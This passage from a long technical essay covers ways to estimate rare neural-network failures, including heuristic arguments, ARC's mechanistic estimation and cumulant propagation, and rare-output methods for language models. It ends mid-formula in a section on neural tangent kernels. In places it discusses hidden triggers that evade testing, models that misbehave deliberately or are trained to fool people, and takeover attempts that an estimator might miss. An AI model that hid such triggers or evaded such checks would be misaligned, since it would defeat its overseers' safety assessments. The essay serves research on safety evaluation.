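| y > 3 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 7,000 | 6 times too low |
| y > 4 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 29 times too low |
| y > 5 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 1.4 billion | over 200 times too low |

Suppose the catastrophe is y > 5. The shortcut would support a claim that it happens on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but the true rate is more than 160 times higher. A developer who ran the network 1,000 times would see y exceed 1 about 108 times, close to the predicted 113, and might consider the shortcut validated.

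With a million runs, the same developer would see y exceed 4 about 19 times, while the shortcut predicts fewer than one. The error grows steadily as the event gets rarer, so anyone who looked at the trend would stop trusting the shortcut long before y > 5. Validation on common events can therefore expose a bad approximation if the developer checks several levels of rarity. It works here because the same mechanism produces both the common and the rare values.

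A rare failure with its own mechanism leaves no such trend. In the earlier example, a test flags an action only when 20 features, each active on one input in a hundred, are active together. Following CSAU, a developer could test the parts separately. A million runs would show each feature about 10,000 times and, if the features are independent, each pair about 100 times. But if a hidden trigger, present in one input in 100 million, switches on all 20 features at once, the failure rate is at least ten times the claimed one in a billion. The trigger changes the frequency of each pair by only one part in 10,000, far too little to notice, and a million runs have about a 1% chance of including it.

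Reactor engineers look for such interactions by running the whole accident in smaller facilities. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to plant hidden triggers in small networks and check whether the derivation detects them. A laboratory experiment is a good substitute for a patient with an implant in an MRI scanner because the same laws govern heating in both. But nobody has shown that a planted trigger in a small network resembles one that arises by itself in a large one. The emergency water experiments are another reason for caution, since TRAC's error changed direction between small scale and full scale.

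The developer can also rely less on the derivation by changing the context of use. Suppose that human engineers review every suggestion and catch 99 out of 100 catastrophic ones. An assistant that fails on one request in ten million would then cause no more harm than an unreviewed one that fails on one in a billion. About 30 million failure-free trials would establish the one-in-ten-million rate with 95% confidence, and the derivation would become supporting evidence with much less influence on the decision. The weak point is the 99% catch rate, which has to hold for strange and rare suggestions as well as ordinary bad ones.

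## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many lie below a given number. They multiply the probabilities that each number in a pair is prime, as if the two were unrelated, then correct for each relation they know of. Christiano and colleagues want to make this style of reasoning precise enough for a computer to apply to a neural network.

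By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 100 million, ln N is about 18.4. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one x in 339 (18.4²), which gives about 294,700 pairs.

But x and x + 2 are related. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, whereas x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, so the estimate doubles. The probability that neither number is divisible by 3 is 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but 1/3 for x and x + 2, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corrections for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36, and those for larger primes approach 1. Together, all these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%. A final refinement accounts for primes being more common among smaller numbers.

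| Step | Twin primes below 100 million |
|---|---|
| Treat x and x + 2 as unrelated | 294,700 |
| Correct for division by 2, 3, 5 and so on | 389,100 |
| Use 1/ln x for each x instead of 1/ln N | 440,368 |
| Actual count | 440,312 |

The final estimate is off by about one part in 8,000, but no proof rules out a further relation that would change it for larger numbers. The first step alone would also give 294,700 pairs of primes that differ by one, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities cover only chance, such as a stretch of numbers that happens to contain few twin primes, and not the possibility that somebody later notices a relation.

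### What a heuristic estimator does

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that would carry out heuristic reasoning mechanically. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns its best estimate of the expression's value. It gives an estimate even with no arguments, and any new argument can change that estimate, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof or disproof.

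*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Given no arguments, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which moves it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

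For a network, the expression could be a failure rate. Suppose a failure requires ten conditions, each true half the time and apparently unrelated. The estimate is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If someone shows that two of the conditions are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 2⁻⁹.

The estimator uses only the arguments people supply, and a valid argument can make its estimate less accurate. For example, let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with true values +1, −1 and −1. With no arguments, the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves it to 1, further from the true value of −1. Someone who chooses which true arguments to supply can usually push the estimate in the direction they want, so a developer could get a low estimated failure rate without stating anything false.

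### The search for consistency conditions

Mathematicians can recognise good heuristic arguments, but nobody has written down rules that distinguish them from bad ones. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six conditions that a reasonable estimator should meet. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and it should never contradict a proof it has been given. If no argument relates two quantities, it should estimate their product by multiplying its estimates of each. They knew of no estimator that meets all six conditions.

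The plausible rule of estimating a quantity as the midpoint between its best proven lower and upper bounds can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B each equal 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product at ½, for a total of 2. The presumption of independence estimates each at ¼, which gives the correct total of 1.

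The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before the estimator is given the digit for √101, its prediction of its next estimate should equal its current estimate, 90. If it predicted an increase, it should already have raised its estimate. This principle is modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A stronger version requires that the error in one estimate also be unrelated to the program's other estimates.

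A program could meet the condition trivially by recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current estimate. The condition also does not directly constrain the program's estimates for simple questions, because it always involves the program's estimate of its own output.

The researchers therefore tried an external test, which required an estimator's errors over a stated family of expressions to average zero and not correlate with certain easily computed quantities. For products of correlated bell-curve variables, finding even a simple estimator that passed was #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. The researchers also tried the test on the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. An estimator that passed sometimes gave negative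 answers for matrices of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator avoided this but failed the test. The researchers concluded that the external approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any formal version of the principle would match people's intuitions.

There is no equivalent of a proof checker for a heuristic argument about a network. People have to judge it by intuitions that come mostly from mathematics, where they can check how often such arguments have been right.

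### The record in number theory

A heuristic argument can estimate how many solutions the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has in positive whole numbers. There are about A² pairs (a, b) of size around A, and each gives a sum of size around Aⁿ. About A of the numbers up to Aⁿ are perfect nth powers, so the probability that a sum of that size is one of them is about A/Aⁿ. The expected number of solutions of size around A is therefore about A³⁻ⁿ. For n = 2 this number grows with A, and there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². For n of 4 or more it shrinks quickly as A grows. Christiano and colleagues calculate a 2.8% chance of any solution for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n together. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s confirmed that there are none.

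For n = 3, the expected number of solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ in positive integers is about the same at every scale, so solutions should be rare but infinite in number. But there are none, because every large solution would come from a smaller one and there are no small solutions. Accounting for this structure changes the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

The same count applied to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ also predicts a constant number of solutions at every scale. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation had no solutions, but Noam Elkies found one in 1988, so the heuristic was right. The smallest solution is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴. The rough count gives the same prediction for both equations, and we can't tell from it which prediction will fail.

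Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic case as unusual. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal standard to guard against their bias. The figure also doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

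Harald Cramér's 1936 random model of the primes failed in a more instructive way. The model counts each number x as prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. For any fixed λ above 2, it predicts about (ln x)^(λ−1) primes between x and x + (ln x)^λ, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that for the real primes, however large λ is, some intervals arbitrarily far along the number line contain too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others contain too few.

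The cause is divisibility by small primes. On average, 2.3 of every ten numbers are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. But this is true of only one of the ten numbers after any multiple of 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), and of four of the next ten. The unevenness is smaller in longer intervals, but Maier showed that it doesn't vanish completely, though mathematicians could reasonably have supposed that it did.

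Counting primes would hardly have revealed the error. For λ = 2.5, Maier's method gives an excess of about 1%. Near x = 10¹⁰⁰, an interval of that length holds about 3,500 primes, so the model's random variation alone would be about 1.7%. Mathematicians knew about the structure responsible, since it also supplies the 32% correction for twin primes. They wrongly judged that it did not matter for this question, and that judgement stood for 49 years. Cramér's model still predicts totals over long ranges well, but it fails for short intervals in special places. Claims about a network's rare failures also concern special cases, so heuristic arguments for them could fail in the same way.

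### Whether every coincidence has a short reason

The case for trusting heuristic estimates depends on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* quotes his 2023 statement that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Center needs two premises to apply this principle to neural networks.

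The first premise is that a sufficiently surprising regularity has a reason. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that, up to a given number, there are usually slightly more primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave remainder 1. Below 100 the count is 13 to 11. Mathematicians now have a heuristic explanation. Christiano and colleagues believe that nobody recognised it for many decades, but they predict that a thorough investigation of any such puzzle would probably find an explanation within months or years.

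Under the premise, a coincidence needs an explanation only if it is too improbable to expect by chance, given the number of places people could have looked. Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur for no reason.

The second premise is that the reason can be stated briefly. Without it, the first would be of little use, because anyone could "explain" a network's behaviour by listing its output on every input. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states the premise for circuits, which are networks of logic gates. If a circuit behaves in a surprising way, there should be a short deductive argument that explains why.

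The Alignment Research Center turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. In a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about a thousand of these would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet for some circuits none do, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

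The Center conjectures that there is a fast checking program that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. The second condition rules out a program that approves everything. Raising 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that a short proof exists whenever a search of this kind has no solution. Most computer scientists think that claim is false. The Center thinks its weaker version is true but probably impossible to prove.

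There is little evidence so far. Neyman reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for less obvious structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* claims that, given a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. If that claim is right and the assumption holds, refuting one of those stronger forms would also refute the weak one. The Center says that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense.

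The best candidate counterexample Christiano and colleagues know of is the consistency of the standard axioms of set theory. If each of the infinitely many possible proofs had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would, yet nobody has found one. This may be because the axioms appear to describe a universe of sets built up in stages, but the researchers cannot say whether that counts as a heuristic explanation without a definition of the term.

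Even if both premises are true, they imply only that a short reason exists. Finding it can take decades, as Chebyshev's puzzle shows, and can be practically impossible when somebody hides structure on purpose, as in encryption.

### Three warning signs

Suppose that an action is catastrophic only if it shows three warning signs, each of which appears on one input in a million. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses a similar example. If the signs are independent, all three appear together on one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while estimating the joint probability directly would take about 10¹⁸. In the Center's example, analysts understand the model well enough to know that the signs are independent. If they had instead looked for a relation and found none, the presumption of independence would give the same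 estimate.

The joint probability is then at most 10⁻⁶, since three signs cannot appear together more often than any one of them does. The presumption of independence accounts for the entire factor of a trillion between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸. As with the one-in-a-billion risk estimates discussed earlier, the chance of a flaw in the argument dominates the total. A 1% chance that some common cause makes the signs always appear together raises the overall probability to about 10⁻⁸. To justify a figure near 10⁻¹⁸, the analysts would have to put the chance of such a cause at about one in a trillion or less. The record in number theory does not support that much confidence, since it includes confident estimates that turned out to be false.

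Testing would reveal signs that always appeared together, but it could easily miss a weaker relation, like the hidden trigger in the earlier example. If each sign appears with the other one time in a hundred, the failure rate is 10⁻⁸, and 3 million runs have only a 3% chance of including a failure.

With 99% confidence that no common cause exists, the derivation still lowers the estimate from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁸. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard people have looked for a relation and how likely they were to find one. Cryptographers have spent years looking for structure in SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, and a large departure from independence would be a major discovery. Nobody has searched a new AI model that thoroughly. A common cause is also to be expected in a model that misbehaves on purpose, because a single decision could produce all three signs.

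The Alignment Research Center would answer that a derivation that misses a common cause is unfinished. If the signs coincide far more often than they would if they were independent, chance can't explain it, so some structure in the network must. A full explanation would include that structure, which would raise the estimate. The Center's standard, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator's error should on average be no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. It doesn't require a proved error limit for each network.

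That standard is too weak to support the figure of 10⁻¹⁸. With as much computation as 3 million samples take, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would meet the standard whenever the true rate was below about one in 3 million. The Center expects estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because those networks have a lot of structure to exploit. For the three warning signs, doing better than sampling would require an explanation of why they are independent, rather than a failure to find a reason why they are not.

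## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

If the three warning signs are independent, the reason is in the network's weights. The Alignment Research Center wants an algorithm that reads the weights and returns the probability of a catastrophic output. It has algorithms that estimate average outputs better than random testing for some networks with random weights, but not yet for trained networks in general.

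### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center states the matching sampling principle as a conjecture about a network M with weights θ, whose output depends on a context c and an input x. For the engineering assistant, c might be the type of project and x the rest of the request. For every network design there should be an estimator G. For every setting of the weights there should also be an explanation π of the network's structure, at most a fixed multiple as long as the weights themselves. G receives θ, π, c and a tolerance ε, and estimates the average output over x. It must run in time

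O(Time(M) / ε²)

which is, up to a constant factor, the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs. Its error, averaged over random contexts, must satisfy

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of estimating the average from N = 1/ε² runs, which equals the variance of one run divided by N. The context prevents an explanation from succeeding just by containing the answer. That would be possible if there were only one average to estimate, but a short explanation cannot list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

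G must also be mechanistic, a term the Center has not formally defined. The conjecture depends on this requirement, because sampling already meets the conditions on time and error. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a network takes 30-bit inputs, a rough heuristic argument puts its average output at 0, and 100 test runs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for the 100 tested inputs out of 2³⁰, and return about 10⁻⁷. It could return 1 only if it were also given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

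In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the researcher Mike Winer says that an estimator cannot assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, either for the whole network or for any part of it. For example, it cannot assume that two units are correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples. Winer warns that his account will not fully convey the concept.

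People don't need to understand the explanation, which the Center expects to be perhaps as large and unreadable as the network. An algorithm would use it instead. An explanation that nobody can find would be useless, so the Center has a second version of the conjecture, in which a program tracks training and builds up the explanation, π, in about the time that training takes. Training the network and producing the explanation would then take roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

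Sometimes a mechanistic estimator can do little better than sampling. Suppose a network's output depends only on the first ten bits of its input, and its values on the 1,024 possible combinations follow no pattern. With time for 512 runs of the network, both methods have a squared error of around 1/512, though the mechanistic estimator's is somewhat lower. This is why the principle requires only that an estimator match sampling.

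### Cumulant propagation

The Center's most developed mechanistic method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way relations that don't show up in any pair of variables. For a bell curve, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve.

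The algorithm starts from inputs that follow independent standard bell curves, with mean 0, variance 1 and all other cumulants zero. It then carries the cumulants through the network one operation at a time. A matrix of weights W turns a mean vector μ into Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants transform in a similar way, and the whole matrix step is exact. The activation function is harder to handle because it is nonlinear. The algorithm calculates its effect on a bell curve with the right mean and variance, adds corrections for the higher cumulants, and drops everything above a chosen order K. After the last layer, it gives the mean of the output.

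Take a single ReLU unit that receives z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The mean of z is 0 and its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of max(z, 0) is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. Here this gives φ(0), or about 0.399. The average of the squared output is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 0.399², or 0.341. The third cumulant is 0.326, since the unit outputs zero half the time and a positive number otherwise. With K = 2 the algorithm discards that 0.326, and with K = 3 it passes it on to the next layer.

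The calculation is exact so far because z follows a bell curve. Errors begin in the next layer. For the small network with output y = max(h₁ − h₂, 0), the K = 2 version of this method is the bell-curve approximation that gave 0.329 instead of 0.282. The third cumulants of h₁ and h₂ cancel in h₁ − h₂, but the difference has a fourth cumulant, κ₄, of 0.559. The leading correction for κ₄ is −κ₄/(24σ³√(2π)), which lowers the estimate to 0.313 and removes about a third of the error.

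Making the network wider helps much more. Suppose the last unit receives the sum of 128 independent differences like h₁ − h₂, scaled down to keep the variance the same. The fourth cumulant is then 128 times smaller, and the bell-curve estimate of the mean is only about 0.04% too high. The shortcut's estimate of how often y exceeds 3 would be about 6% too low, whereas for the small network it was six times too low. The sum of many unrelated quantities is close to a bell curve, so the method works best in wide networks whose units are nearly unrelated.

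The accuracy of the estimate also depends on which terms are dropped. For two different units whose inputs have a correlation of 0.1, the leading term of the activation formula gives an output covariance of 0.0250, close to the true 0.0258. For a unit's covariance with itself, the same term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network does not reduce that error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such cases separately. When they removed this adjustment and a similar one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

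### Results for wide random networks

In a May 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with n units in each layer, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. Each weight comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Sampling takes 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total, to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The basic algorithm takes as long as sampling to reach that error. An improved version takes n/ε², which is n times faster, provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

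These running times follow from how the error and the number of operations depend on K. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ and takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. If the required mean squared error, ε², is slightly below 1/nᴷ, the algorithm needs order K + 1, which takes nᴷ⁺² operations, or about n²/ε². From the third order up, the improved version stores the largest set of cumulants in a compressed form, which saves a factor of n without changing the answer.

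The theorems have formal proofs, but they bound only the error averaged over random networks. If the average squared error is ε², at most one random network in a hundred can have a squared error above 100ε². This does not bound the error for any particular network, so its estimate is still a non-rigorous derivation. The theorems are also about the limit as the width n grows, so they do not show how wide a network must be before the algorithm has an advantage.

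Wu and colleagues therefore tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths of up to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They obtained the true averages from about 17 billion runs of each network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the improved algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, they did better than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth as many operations. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, increasing K could make the estimates worse.

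These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often run slower than sampling because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise them for real hardware. The researchers expect that more engineering would fix this.

Tests on rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers replaced the last activation function in four-layer networks with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 sample runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need about 6 million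 runs to match that accuracy, roughly 1,100 times as many. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below the point where sampling became worse than guessing zero.

This is the best evidence so far that a derivation from the weights can measure what testing cannot. But a random network's rare events come from the same mechanism as its common ones, as with the small network's large values of y, so the tests do not show whether the method would find a rare failure with its own cause, such as a hidden trigger.

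### Rare outputs of trained language models

Wu and Hilton had already studied trained transformers with one, two and four layers in 2024. They built eight artificial input distributions, such as random fragments of Python code or strings of Spanish words, and asked how often a model would output a particular next word. For each model and distribution, they used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true frequencies and selected 256 words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these words to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

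One approach is importance sampling, which tests inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for how they were chosen. Suppose a failure happens only if the input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. A tester could draw inputs that contain the word half the time. Each failure then counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5, or two millionths, of a failure. If 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn this way fail, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 5 million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the model more likely to output the target word.

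Their other approach was to fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extend it into the tail. The more successful of its two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing each of the 65,536 measured values of one part with each value of the other gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples. QLD uses the presumption of independence, but it would not satisfy Winer's rule because it also relies on samples to learn how the activity varies.

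Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD. The simpler alternative to QLD, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target word's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same answer for every word. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. In an extreme case, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is then computationally infeasible, but treating the hash function as random immediately gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

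The ranking of the methods depends on how the comparison scores errors. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, because many methods returned estimates of exactly zero, for which their score is undefined. Nobody would know those probabilities for a deployed model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a score that needs no such adjustment and applies it to the same models and inputs. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest words. QLD never did, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words.

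The same paper introduces another method, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts from simulated internal activity, keeps the cases closest to producing the target word, varies them slightly and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. If one case in ten passes each of six thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, as they might be in a safety assessment, QLD scored better because it tends to overestimate.

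QLD's errors on these models therefore resemble those of a conservative approximation, but nobody has proved that QLD always errs on the safe side, as engineers have proved of the lower-bound theorem. The new method made some severe underestimates, which the researchers traced to a poor match between the simulated and real activity. Estimates for the rarest words are also hard to check, because a word with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency is itself uncertain.

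### From random weights to trained ones

The Center compares its plan to a proof by induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the estimate of the network's behaviour after each step of training, and the Center expects this to be much harder than the base case.

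Training breaks cumulant propagation because it can make specific high-order relations important. Suppose a network has twenty internal features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the twentieth always equals the product of the other nineteen. Any nineteen of them are independent, so every cumulant that involves fewer than twenty of the features is the same as if all twenty were independent. But the product of all twenty is always +1, so if the network fails whenever that product is +1, it fails every time. An estimator that stops at order 19 would put the failure rate at one half. Including order 20 in a layer of 256 units would require tracking about 10⁴⁸ cumulants. Random weights are very unlikely to create such a relation, but training favours any relation that reduces the loss.

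The Center proposes using the explanation π to identify which high-order relations to track. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution, which would be a compressed description of the network. The Center reports substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

Depth is a problem even for random weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight, while sampling error does not grow with depth. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that even the random-network step "remains incomplete" and invites outsiders to improve on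 the Center's methods. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the Center, calls the goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard".

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a main round starting on 18 June, with 32-layer random networks of width 256 and total prizes of over $150,000. Contestants may use any method. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), by the contestant skye_nygaard, reports an adjusted error score 4.2 times lower than the contest's sampling reference on 50 public networks. Before adjustment, the squared error was only about 2.7 times lower. The entry runs every network on the same carefully chosen set of inputs, so it is not mechanistic. The result is self-reported, but it shows that testing with better-chosen inputs can compete with mechanistic estimation.

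The theorems assume bell-curve inputs, whereas a deployed model receives requests from people. Winer accepts that how often users will ask for homework help has to be measured because it can't be deduced. He would learn the input distribution from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically, because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, possibly even to fool them, and nothing has optimised nature in that way. This argument is reasonable for ordinary requests but weaker for users who search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The Center has spent very little time on the problem.

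### The programme's prospects

Winer says the Center does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding a network's structure and passing it to an estimator, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if this continued. The Center also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour to align a model to, which he considers the most neglected part of the work. Another hope is to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but Winer says he cannot begin to explain how. He also says that someone could in principle scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that nobody could analyse them, which is one reason to watch training as it happens.

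Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) he describes the programme as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, a version of the no-coincidence principle. The second, which he gives less than a 50% chance, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

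Overall, Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically and efficiently explaining models trained on real-world data. He adds in the comments below the post that the Center cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the tiny models in its AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone. One of those models has 432 parameters, according to a commenter.

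Even a successful estimator would estimate only the quantities people chose. Christiano says it would never report that a model was trying to take over. It could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should rise sharply when a takeover attempt began. The estimate might not rise if the model could take over in a way that an investigation would miss.

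Christiano still considers the work worthwhile. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and regards the Center's approach as the most promising backup. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach will fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

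## Neural tangent kernel theory and the networks it does not describe

Cumulant propagation works on random weights but breaks down once training has shaped them. Neural tangent kernel theory avoids this difficulty only for networks whose weights hardly move during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that an infinitely wide network learns in the same way as a linear model, so people can calculate the outcome of training without running it. The proofs are sound, but within about two years experiments showed that useful networks mostly do not train this way.

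### Turning training into a linear equation

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output on input x, where θ is the list of all its weights, and let θ₀ be the random starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though not in the input.

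Now suppose the network trains on examples x₁, x₂ and so on, with targets y₁, y₂ and so on, to reduce the squared loss, ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent in very small steps moves the weights at the rate −Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). Each movement of the weights also changes the output on every other input. For any input x, the output changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

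The neural tangent kernel K(x, x₁) is the dot product of the network's gradients at the inputs x and x₁. If it is large, correcting an error on x₁ changes the output on x a lot. If it is zero, the correction does not change the output on x.

This equation is exact for very small steps, but K itself usually changes as the weights move. If K stays constant, the equation has a simple solution. With one training example, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−Kt), so when K = 2 it falls by 90% in a time of 1.15. With many examples, K becomes a matrix of values for every pair, and the outputs on the training set are

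f(t) = y + e^(−Kt)(f(0) − y)

K also determines the network's output on a new input x. If the network starts with an output of zero and trains for a long time, its final output on x is K(x, X)K⁻¹y, a weighted sum of the training targets y, where X stands for all the training inputs. Suppose there are two training examples, and K is 1 between each example and itself and 0 between the two examples. A new input with kernel values of 0.9 and 0.1 to these examples will get the output 0.9y₁ + 0.1y₂, and we can calculate both weights before training begins.

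Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant throughout any fixed length of training in the limit where the hidden layers become infinitely wide, one after another. Although the starting weights are random, K approaches a fixed function in this limit, which depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the spread of the starting weights. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the rectifier, but Jacot and colleagues used rectifiers in their experiments and thought the assumption unnecessary.

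Their experiments were small. In a four-layer network with 500 units per layer, the kernel grew visibly over 200 training steps, but with 10,000 units per layer it hardly changed. Even networks only 50 units wide produced outputs close to the theory's predictions after training, but they had only four training points to fit.

### Lazy training

A model with two weights is enough to show when the kernel stays constant. Let f(x) = αuvx, where u and v are weights and α is a fixed number. The single training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the weights start at u = 1 and v = 0, so the first output is zero. The gradient is (αv, αu), so the kernel at x = 1 is

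K = α²(u² + v²)

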